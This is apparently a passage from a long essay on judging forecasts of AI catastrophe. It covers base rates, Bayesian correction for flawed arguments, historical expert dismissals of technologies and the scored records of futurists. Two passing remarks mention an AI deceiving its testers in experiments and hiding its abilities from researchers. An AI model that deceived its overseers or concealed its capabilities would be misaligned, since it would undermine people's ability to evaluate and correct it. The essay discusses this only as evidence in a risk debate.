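The share of warnings that came true isn't enough to judge a forecaster by, either. Suppose nine in ten of a group's past warnings were false. If only 1% of all the things the group considered were dangerous, the things it warned about were dangerous ten times as often as average, and its warnings had a likelihood ratio of 11. If 10% were dangerous, the warnings were uninformative. If 30% were dangerous, the warnings were evidence of safety. A critic who cites the false warnings therefore also needs to know how common danger was among the cases the group didn't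 warn about, which a list of famous failures doesn't include.

### Correcting a forecast and reversing it

Forecasts can be consistently too high or too low and still be useful. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the channel's forecasts with the actual weather at 42 places in the United States over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time, but forecasts from 40% to 90% were about right.

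The 20% forecasts were badly biased, but correcting them would have been better than ignoring them. It rained in about 18% of the same-day periods overall, so someone who ignored the forecast would have put the chance of rain at 18%. Someone who knew about the bias could have read "20%" as 5.5%. In the odds formula, a 20% forecast had a likelihood ratio of about 0.27, which means it was nearly four times as likely for a dry period as for a wet one.

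A pessimist's warning, too, may still be alarming after a listener corrects for the pessimism. If the kind of disaster in question normally has a 1% chance, a listener who lowers the pessimist's estimate from 50% to 10% still puts the risk at ten times the usual level.

Reversing a forecast makes sense only if the forecaster's beliefs tend to be the opposite of the truth. Piovarchy (2023), in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, calls such people *anti-reliable* and distinguishes them from *unreliable* people, whose beliefs have little or no connection with the truth. Unreliable people are common, and their beliefs are uninformative. Anti-reliable people would be very informative, but there are hardly any of them. Being consistently wrong requires tracking the evidence as closely as being consistently right, just as guessing every coin toss wrong is as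 hard as guessing every one right.

Piovarchy thinks people overestimate how common anti-reliability is because they confuse two kinds of question. Someone who knows nothing will be wrong about almost every open question, such as what year a technology will arrive. The same person will get about half of true-or-false questions right, so it doesn't help to believe either their answers or the opposite. Anti-reliable people also usually depend on someone reliable. Piovarchy's example is a university security guard who attends scientists' lectures and, suspecting a conspiracy, believes the opposite of whatever they say. Betting against the guard would work, but only because it means indirectly agreeing with the scientists.

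Reversing a forecast also gives little guidance when there are many possible answers. If a hopeless forecaster says that AI will surpass humans in 2031, believing the opposite rules out 2031 but doesn't help a listener choose between 2028, 2045 and never.

### When nobody knows how good the forecaster is

We knew the exact error rates of A and B, but a real listener often has to judge a claim and its source at the same time. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares mathematical models of this problem. In the simplest, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, the source either always tells the truth or answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which.

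Suppose a listener gives a 10% prior probability that a technology is dangerous and a 50% probability that the forecaster is reliable. A reliable forecaster warns only if the technology is dangerous, and an unreliable one tosses a coin to decide whether to warn. The probability of a warning is then 75% if the technology is dangerous (a 50% chance of a reliable forecaster, plus half of the other 50%) and 25% if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a warning raises the listener's probability of danger from 10% to 25%. Because the warning was surprising, it also lowers the probability that the forecaster is reliable from 50% to about 17%.

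So the listener ends up more worried about the technology and less trusting of the forecaster. Both changes are right, and they come from the same calculation. The listener would be wrong to then go back to 10% because the forecaster is probably unreliable. The figure of 25% already includes the drop in trust, so lowering it for that reason would count the same surprise twice. People risk making this mistake when they lose respect for a researcher because the researcher predicts catastrophe, and then dismiss the prediction because they don't respect the researcher.

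Erik Olsson's model, the other main one in the comparison, is more general because it also allows for sources that systematically say the opposite of the truth. But if a listener initially thinks a source is right only 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a warning from that source lowers the listener's estimate of the risk from 10% to about 4.5%. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that the listener's starting assumptions can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. Someone who assumes that doomsayers are always wrong will find every new warning reassuring solely because of that assumption.

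### Forecasts that rest on an argument

Most people who make claims about catastrophe from AI don't have hundreds of scored predictions on the subject. They offer arguments, which may contain mistakes. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how to allow for such mistakes. They were interested in fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole.

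Their starting point is that a report giving a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe really gives the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. To get the total risk, a reader must also consider what happens if it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the claim that the argument is sound, and write ¬A for "not A":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a mistake in the report.

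For most arguments, one in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

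An argument can be flawed in its calculation, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was flawed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. An argument is sound only if its calculation, model and theory are all right, so checking the calculation isn't enough.

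Colliders provide an example of a flawed reassurance. A 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine, put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it estimated.

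The physicists' argument did have a flaw. They had reasoned that the collider was safe because natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. But people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reassurance was right even though the argument for it was faulty. A flaw in a reassurance or a warning doesn't prove its conclusion false, which is why the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed.

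Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) answers this with physicist Lisa Randall's remark that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty about its assumptions is much greater. "Meaningless" is a bit strong, since a good argument can still lower the estimated risk a lot, but the chance of a mistake in the physics is much higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

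### Why extreme forecasts suffer most

Here is the calculation for a reassurance about AI. A company reports that its new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. An outside reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the company's argument is flawed and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

This estimate is 500 times the company's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the company got its figure down to one in a trillion, the reader's estimate would still be about 1 in 2,000. To lower that much further, the company would have to reduce the chance of a flaw or the risk if a flaw exists.

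Now take a warning. Someone argues that building superintelligence has a 99% chance of ending in disaster. A reader gives the argument a 20% chance of being flawed, and thinks the risk is 10% if it is:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.81, or 81%

The chance of avoiding disaster has gone from 1% to 19%, which is a big difference to anyone deciding whether it is worth trying to make AI safe. With those doubts, even an argument that disaster was certain could raise the reader's estimate only to 82%. The estimated risk is still high, though. To get from 99% to a small figure, a reader would have to think that the argument was very probably flawed and that the risk was low without it.

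The forecast moves by the chance of a flaw times the distance between the forecast and the risk if the argument is flawed. Suppose that risk is 10% and the chance of a flaw is 20%. A forecast of 99% then falls by about 18 percentage points, while a forecast of 30% falls by 4. A very low forecast moves little in percentage points but enormously in proportion. The change from one in a million to 1 in 2,000 matters because the harm is so large. Ord and colleagues say that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire, by contrast, wouldn't be worth the trouble.

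Ord and his co-authors point out that almost any other value is higher than an estimate close to zero, and lower than one close to 100%. They are answering the objection that a mistake could go either way, so the true risk could just as well be lower than the estimate. Scott Alexander gives a fuller answer in an earlier essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, the true chance might be even higher. But before seeing the model he would have said 50%, and only strong evidence should move him far from that, so any weakness in the evidence pulls him back towards 50%. If a madman reported that an angel had given him the same figure, nobody would accept it on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

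Alexander also gives an exception. The chance that Bob wins a lottery with a billion players is one in a billion, and doubts about how lotteries work shouldn't raise it. The draw may be fixed, but it is no more likely to be fixed for Bob than for anyone else. One in a billion was already the prior, so the doubts leave the estimate unchanged. People who disagree about AI may really disagree about whether extinction is like Bob winning, one strange outcome out of an immense number, or more like the loss of an election between two serious candidates. Doubts about a reassurance barely matter in the first case but matter a great deal in the second. The formula can't decide between these, because it takes the prior, the risk without the argument, as an input.

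Forecasts in the middle of the range can need correcting too, especially if the forecaster reached them by multiplying probabilities. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity at 2.6%. He listed five ways this might not happen and gave each a probability: 10% that nobody builds such an AI, 70% that ordinary training keeps it safe, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut it down, and 20% that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

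In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the alignment researcher Max Harms objects that one can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. There may also be routes to disaster that the stages leave out. Harms shows that the same method can make disaster look likely. If humanity has to survive each of the next hundred years and someone casually gives each year a 99% chance, the chance of doom is 63%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage breakdown is seriously wrong, and a 20% risk of disaster if it is. The total risk is then 0.8 × 2.6% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 6%. This is more than double the original estimate of 2.6%, but far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book Bentham's Bulldog was reviewing.

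### Does this prove too much?

A reassurance can be good enough even though no argument is certain to be sound. Someone could refuse to drop a pencil in case it destroyed the world, but Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal and the two possibilities cancel out. Advanced AI is different, because people have proposed specific ways in which it might cause a catastrophe. Whether those proposals are any good is a question about AI that can't be settled with the formula.

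They also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose someone raised a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million on their advice. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the figures in safety reports at face value, that person should lower the estimate to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the original figure.

Finding several arguments that don't depend on each other is a better response to a poor record than giving up on forecasting. The black hole analysis that Mangano co-wrote gives three, each covering the case in which the previous ones fail. The first is that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. The second is that black holes stable enough not to evaporate would also be unable to lose their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already done their damage. The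 third is that stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Suppose the AI company had two independent arguments for the one-in-a-million figure, each with a 1% chance of a flaw. The chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the total risk would fall from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170,000. A second independent argument for doom would similarly raise the 81% to about 95%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because arguments for the same conclusion may share an assumption, such as that researchers would notice an AI hiding its abilities (in arguments for safety) or that an AI will pursue a single goal without limit (in arguments for doom).

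### What has to be true for the calculation to work

The percentages for A and B describe past technologies, so they are useful for a new technology only if it resembles the old ones and forecasters approach it in the same way. Even a record of thousands of forecasts may not meet this condition. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by about five percentage points on average, but its seven-day forecasts slightly understated it. According to Bickel and Kim, human forecasters rarely changed the computer-generated forecasts for more than six days ahead. Someone who had learned from the same-day forecasts to lower the channel's numbers would have adjusted the seven-day forecasts in the wrong direction.

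When it isn't clear whether a record carries over to a new subject, the record counts for less, whether it is good or bad, and the listener can include that doubt in the likelihood ratio. Suppose there is an even chance that B's skill doesn't extend to AI, in which case B would warn 10% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The probability of a warning is then 15% if AI is dangerous and 6% if it is safe. The ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and B's warning raises a 10% risk to about 22% instead of 53%. If B's record is irrelevant, the warning leaves the risk at 10%.

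Evidence inside an argument can fail to carry over in the same way. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that assured readers uranium could not blow up New York. French physicists had found that a chain reaction in uranium under water soon died out, because the neutrons it released were too fast to split many more atoms. They warned that this might be true only under the conditions of their experiment, but according to the article most scientists thought it was probably true in general. Engineers then changed the conditions by slowing the neutrons down to make reactors, and by using material that fast neutrons could split to make bombs.

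Engineers are trying to make AI more reliable, so Sandberg sees the same weakness in arguments that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to do much harm. Warnings about AI can have this weakness too. If a model deceives its testers in a contrived experiment, that is evidence about later models only to the extent that their training and situation are similar.

The listener also has to avoid counting evidence twice. A forecaster who repeats the base rate adds nothing for someone who has already used it as their prior. Similarly, the correction for flawed arguments applies only to numbers derived from an argument, such as the collider estimates. When Evan Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance of extinction, or a sceptic gives 0.1%, the figure may be an overall judgement that already allows for the chance of error. In that case, correcting it would count the same doubt twice. The listener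 can check this by asking forecasters whether their number is what their argument implies or what they believe overall.

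## Do past dismissals of new technologies discredit reassurances?

People who distrust reassurances about AI tell the same few stories. Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, tells three of them in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. One is Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which by Ord's account came the night before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and four years later he oversaw the first one. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, two years before he and his brother flew.

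Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) used these stories before Ord did. Stuart Russell told the Rutherford story in 2014 and used Fermi's remark in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

Ord draws a modest conclusion from the three stories. He grants that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, "but not to bet our lives against it", because "their track record just isn't good enough for that." Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that important technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists working on them. He therefore expects no clear signal that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is close until someone has built it. Because "very often" is a claim about frequency, the stories support it much less than they support Ord's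 conclusion.

Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with Ord's conclusion but thinks the stories support it less clearly than they seem to. Much of his evidence comes from Ord's own footnotes.

### Checking the three stories

Rutherford's remark helped cause the discovery that refuted it. According to Ord's footnote, his confident pessimism grated on Szilard, who set out to find a way to do what Rutherford had called impossible. Historians disagree about exactly when Szilard had the idea and how much of the problem he had solved. Aird thought the remark's influence on Szilard made Rutherford's mistake less surprising, because the discovery hadn't simply been about to happen anyway. A commenter replied that this influence made things worse. The commenter argued that Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt an epochal discovery, and that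 if dismissals regularly did this, the greatest dangers would come from whatever experts ruled out most firmly. Aird partly agreed, but he doubts that forecasts backfire often enough to make experts wrong more often than right.

The commenter is correct about anyone who relied on Rutherford. A government that stopped thinking about atomic weapons because of his remark would have been equally misled whether Szilard was working out of irritation or by coincidence. AI researchers can be provoked too. Yudkowsky describes a conference at which people had to name something AI would not be able to do soon. Demis Hassabis was in the room, and everyone knew that if they named something too easy, he would have DeepMind do it.

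Ord also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford foresaw a weapon of mass destruction and was hiding this. Ord thinks the lesson would be the same, since the public still couldn't trust a leading authority's confident statement. Aird thinks the lesson would be narrower, about experts who have a reason to conceal what they believe. If Rutherford was hiding something, his remark isn't evidence that experts forecast badly, but it would still be a reason to ask whether someone offering reassurance about AI has a motive to hide the danger.

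Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when asked what he meant, he said ten percent. (The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent isn't remote if people may die of it.) Yudkowsky reports the same estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. This may not have been a bad forecast. Its Brier score is 0.81, which is poor, but a perfectly calibrated person gets that score on one in ten of their 10% forecasts. We would need a larger sample of Fermi's predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out, to tell whether he was overconfident or unlucky.

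One commenter thought Fermi's 10% was a red herring. Fermi must have lacked most of the information he needed, since he thought a reactor was probably impossible less than four years before he ran the first one. That is good evidence that forecasting new technology is hard, but not that Fermi misjudged how much he knew, which is what matters to someone deciding how far to trust an expert's stated probability.

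The same commenter made the better point that listeners who heard "remote possibility" and imagined one in a thousand ended up with the wrong belief, even if Fermi's own belief was reasonable. Andrew Ng once compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The commenter wrote that the debate about AI would look very different if everybody knew that experts who talk like this mean 10%, but doubted that they mean anything so high.

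Asking for a number would at least settle what a vague forecast means. Muehlhauser repeats a possible example of the misunderstanding that can otherwise result. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. Kennedy approved the invasion, which failed.

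Wright's story has the weakest source. It comes from a speech Wright gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, seven years after the supposed remark. Aird suggests that he may have made it up to improve the story of the invention, misremembered, or said it in a moment of frustration without meaning it as a prediction. A commenter correctly objected that these are speculations, and Wright may well have said it. But it would have been a gloomy remark to his brother rather than a public assurance by an authority, and nobody would have relied on it.

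Ord also refers to a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought that heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades away. Yudkowsky links to such a list, so Aird looked up its first and last quotations. One seemed to be genuine. Aird found the other only on pages that used it for inspiration and gave no source.

Another commenter objected to Aird that someone determined to excuse a failed prediction can nearly always find a way, and doubted that these examples are any murkier than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. The warning is fair, and anyone who excuses Fermi because he privately meant 10% should be equally willing to ask what someone who wrongly predicted disaster privately meant.

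### How many dismissals were there?

Yudkowsky also uses nuclear engineering as a whole, which Aird counts as a fourth case. Most people learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replies that this was a wartime military project so secret that nobody told Harry Truman about it until he became president. Even so, the British, Germans and Soviets had programmes of their own. In 2020 Aird thought that AI research was far more open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, answered in the comments that its openness at the time of the decisive advances is what matters, and that it would probably be closed by then.

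Aird's main objection is that even if all four cases were clear failures, they would be very weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because Ord and Yudkowsky were presumably looking for failures or already knew of some. Suppose experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies. There would be 10 failures to choose from if they were right 99% of the time, and 990 if they were right 1% of the time. Someone who wants four striking examples will find them in either case, so the examples have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two hypotheses.

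If four dismissals were picked at random, rather than for being wrong, and all four turned out wrong, that would be strong evidence that experts are unreliable. The chance of this is one in 100 million if experts are right 99% of the time, and 96% if they are right 1% of the time.

Aird adds that three writers cited the same murky cases, which might be weak evidence that clear cases are hard to find. He admits he didn't search for any. It seems more likely that the writers copied from each other, as he also suggests.

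Citing only successful predictions is as misleading as citing only experts' mistakes. The SF Encyclopedia, a reference work on science fiction, lists developments that novelists anticipated, including metal fatigue in aircraft, the subject of a 1948 thriller that Nevil Shute wrote shortly before it caused several crashes. But it adds that the list "proves very little", since a dozen predictions were wrong for every correct one.

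Kokotajlo replied to Aird that hand-picked examples are still informative if the set they come from is small. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% took almost the whole world by surprise. He thought both might rank in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10% for that group. These are minimums because nobody has checked the other advances. Aird accepted the argument, noting that it applies to the most important technologies and not to technology forecasts in general. Advanced AI would surely be among the most important technologies, so that is the right group for this debate.

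Kokotajlo's percentage is the share of important technologies that arrived as a surprise, but someone who has just heard an expert dismiss a technology wants to know the share of *dismissed* technologies that arrived anyway. To calculate that, we would also need to count the dismissed technologies that never arrived, such as perpetual motion machines.

Experts can dismiss many technologies that later succeed and still be right in most of their dismissals. Suppose that people seriously propose 1,000 technologies and half of them eventually work. Experts dismiss 100 of the 500 that work and 400 of the 500 that don't. A critic could then quote 100 mistaken dismissals, covering one in five of the successful technologies. Yet 80% of the experts' dismissals would be right, and hearing that experts had dismissed a technology should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that it will work from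 50% to 20%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how Ord can be right even if expert dismissals are good evidence. A fall from 50% to 20% is a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but it isn't nearly enough to rely on if the technology could kill everyone.

### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

Rutherford, Fermi and Wright were talking about what people would be able to build. The 1940 *Scientific American* article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" is a closer match for reassurances about AI catastrophe because it was about a danger. It assured readers that uranium couldn't blow up New York. According to the article, people had heard that the uranium samples at Columbia University might explode, and the press and the populace had "raised a hue and cry". News of German fission research had also abruptly stopped for some months in 1939, which added to the alarm.

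In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg points out that the article appeared two years before the Manhattan Project began, so it probably wasn't disinformation. He reads it as an honest account of what scientists then believed. This makes it a clearer case of sincere dismissal than Rutherford's, which could have been an attempt at concealment.

The article was partly right, since the samples at Columbia did not blow up New York, but it was wrong to generalise from the French experiment. Similarly, someone who says that a current AI system can't cause a catastrophe may be right, and may have tested the system well, without having shown anything about the systems that will replace it.

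Sandberg gives three conditions under which an argument from present limits to future safety can work:

1. Nobody can change the conditions that produce the limit.
2. The result extends smoothly to conditions that nobody has tested.
3. The thing that is impossible is relevant to the risk.

Sandberg joins these with "or", which suggests that any one of them would be enough. But the third seems necessary in every case, because even a permanent limit can't make anyone safe if it has nothing to do with the danger. His example is the claim that AI systems will always hallucinate, or state some falsehoods as fact. He accepts that this may be true, but people also believe and say false things, and some of those people are very dangerous.

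A sound reassurance must therefore rest on a relevant limit that is either fixed or predictable. Dismissals of perpetual motion rest on a fixed limit, since a machine that ran forever while doing work would violate the conservation of energy. The 1940 article fails this test because engineers soon changed the conditions it relied on.

Examining the reason for a dismissal is more useful than looking up how often experts have been wrong. Experts who say "it can't happen" may be relying on a law of physics, a difficulty that nobody has yet overcome, or just their own failure to think of a method. They can sound equally confident in all three cases.

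Sandberg connects the 1940 mistake to two kinds of error that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described in *Profiles of the Future*. A *failure of nerve* means refusing to follow known facts or trends to their conclusion, which often leads people to call something impossible when it isn't. A *failure of imagination* means not looking beyond what is known, or not admitting that anything might be there. Rutherford's remark looks like a failure of imagination, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. By 1940 physicists knew about fission and were arguing over whether it could sustain itself, so the *Scientific American* writer needed much less imagination to see the danger.

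A failure of nerve is easier to identify after the technology has arrived. Someone in 1901 who extrapolated from the trend in glider flights to powered aircraft would have been right, but many people have extrapolated from trends to technologies that never arrived. Finding out whether people more often dismiss technologies that arrive or predict ones that don't requires scoring a large number of forecasts.

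### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser noticed that people arguing about whether long-range forecasting is possible mostly use anecdotes, citing either old forecasts that look prescient or ones that failed badly. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead and found a few, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

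Many of the old forecasts are too vague to check. One prediction from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available by 2000. This might mean one vaccine against everything, one vaccine against several diseases, or the wide use of many vaccines. Other forecasts are precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000, but the two sources that could settle it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

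Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and few seem to have had much reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most famous of these projects ever checked the results. Without a simple rule or a poll from the time to compare them with, it is also hard to know whether the forecasts were difficult.

Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 forecasts to get around some of these problems, but the scoring introduced new ones. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975 someone correctly described the antennas that America's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The researchers scored this forecast as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

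Forecasters with good records can also be badly overconfident. Muehlhauser (2017) examined *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 paper had judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90% to 95% confident, which would make them grossly overconfident. As with Tetlock's overconfident experts, a reader who allowed for the overconfidence might still have learned a lot from their forecasts.

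### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky tried to find forecasters that he clearly hadn't chosen for their accuracy. He was then co-chief executive of the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and had warned against selecting those famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky remembered that people talk about the "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up who they were, and paid Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

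Arb used only their non-fiction. It searched 475 files, covering about a third of what they had written, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous, with near misses counted as ambiguous. Arb guessed how far each prediction departed from conventional wisdom at the time, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table covers predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead, and "hard" ones scored 4 or 5. One column of percentages leaves out the ambiguous predictions, and the next counts them as wrong.

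| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong | Hard predictions, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 to 11 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 to 10 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 to 16 |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Asimov also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke had a similar success rate, but Karnofsky found his correct predictions less interesting. Heinlein did badly, and his few successes included predicting that nobody would invent time travel.

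Karnofsky judges the three writers collectively mediocre but not hopeless, which he considers fine for people who were mostly guessing. He admits there is no clear standard for "fine". Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. The strictest group, hard technology predictions with a definite date, contains only 11 right and 7 wrong predictions across all three writers.

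### Why another scorer got 7%

The programmer Dan Luu also took his forecasters from an existing list, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He scored the technologist Ray Kurzweil at 7% for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

Luu's results differ from Arb's partly because Luu scored different people. But he also disagrees with Karnofsky about how to score, and Kurzweil is the best example because several people have scored him. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy. Luu got his 7% figure by scoring the same list Diamandis had cited.

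In another project, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reports that 52% were plainly false and that false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects that these percentages pooled all the ratings, even though volunteers chose which predictions to skip. When Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false".

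That leaves 70 predictions in the middle. Karnofsky gives some credit for the better ones, while Luu thinks anything short of "true" is false as written. Most of the disagreement over whether Kurzweil's record is mediocre or terrible is about these 70.

The choice between strict and generous scoring makes a big difference even for someone who forecasts well. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a set of predictions from 2004. He says he would have given Yegge 7 or 8 if he had scored generously, as people often do with futurists.

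Luu also thinks Arb counted some passages as correct even though they predicted nothing. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport boring. Others were claims that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend would become more important. He would have excluded these, so the last percentage column in the table doesn't show what his method would give for Asimov.

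Jonny Spicer ran a small check on Arb's scoring, described in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by having language models extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. Ten of the extracted predictions were also in Arb's set, and 7 of those received the same score. The models generally scored more harshly than Arb. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the sample is very small and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's.

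Luu is right that Karnofsky's percentages are generous, and right to object to giving credit for passages that contain no prediction. But a strict score isn't always more useful, because how much a near miss should count depends on what the listener wants to do with the forecast. If somebody says that a dangerous technology will arrive by 2019 and it arrives in 2027, a strict scorer marks the forecast wrong, but anyone who prepared for the danger will be glad they listened.

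Even when judged generously, Kurzweil's forecasting record is only partly defensible, because his correct predictions tended to be the safe ones. He correctly predicted that no giant economic collapse would stop growth and that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. In 2001 he made a much bolder prediction, that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and it was quite wrong.

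### Most of the errors ran the other way

Rutherford expected too little, but the futurists mostly expected too much. Clarke predicted robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, and Heinlein made outlandish predictions about space travel. Karnofsky's tables don't separate predictions that something would happen from predictions that it wouldn't, but the wrong predictions in his examples are nearly always about inventions that failed to appear. Predictions of slower progress did better. Asimov correctly wrote that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and many of Clarke's correct predictions also suggested that progress wouldn't be too exciting.

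The low scores don't help someone who wants to discredit reassurances. If Luu's 3% to 10% fairly measures how often bold technological predictions come true on time, then people should usually doubt such predictions, and an expert who calls one far-fetched will usually be right. Karnofsky's higher scores give more support to people who predict dramatic advances, and he used them for that purpose. Neither set of scores measures how often experts are right when they dismiss a prediction.

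Testing these arguments would require collecting past dismissals, including those that turned out to be correct. As a partial substitute, Kokotajlo suggested taking AI Impacts' list of technologies that broke sharply with earlier trends and looking up what experts were saying just before each one. This would reduce the problem of hand-picked examples, but the list contains only technologies that arrived, so it wouldn't show how often dismissed technologies never arrive.

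The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's essay, winning all 23 of his bets. Luu included him from memory as a contrast to the futurists, so he isn't part of a fair sample. Caplan waits for people to make strong and unrealistic claims, then bets against them. He was sometimes lucky. In one bet, made in 2008, he wagered that all the European Union's large members would still belong to it when 2020 began, and Britain left at the end of that January. Luu thinks the bets are informative because Caplan chooses them well, but points out that someone using his method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record is therefore a good reason to doubt the next wild claim, but poor evidence that no dramatic change is coming.

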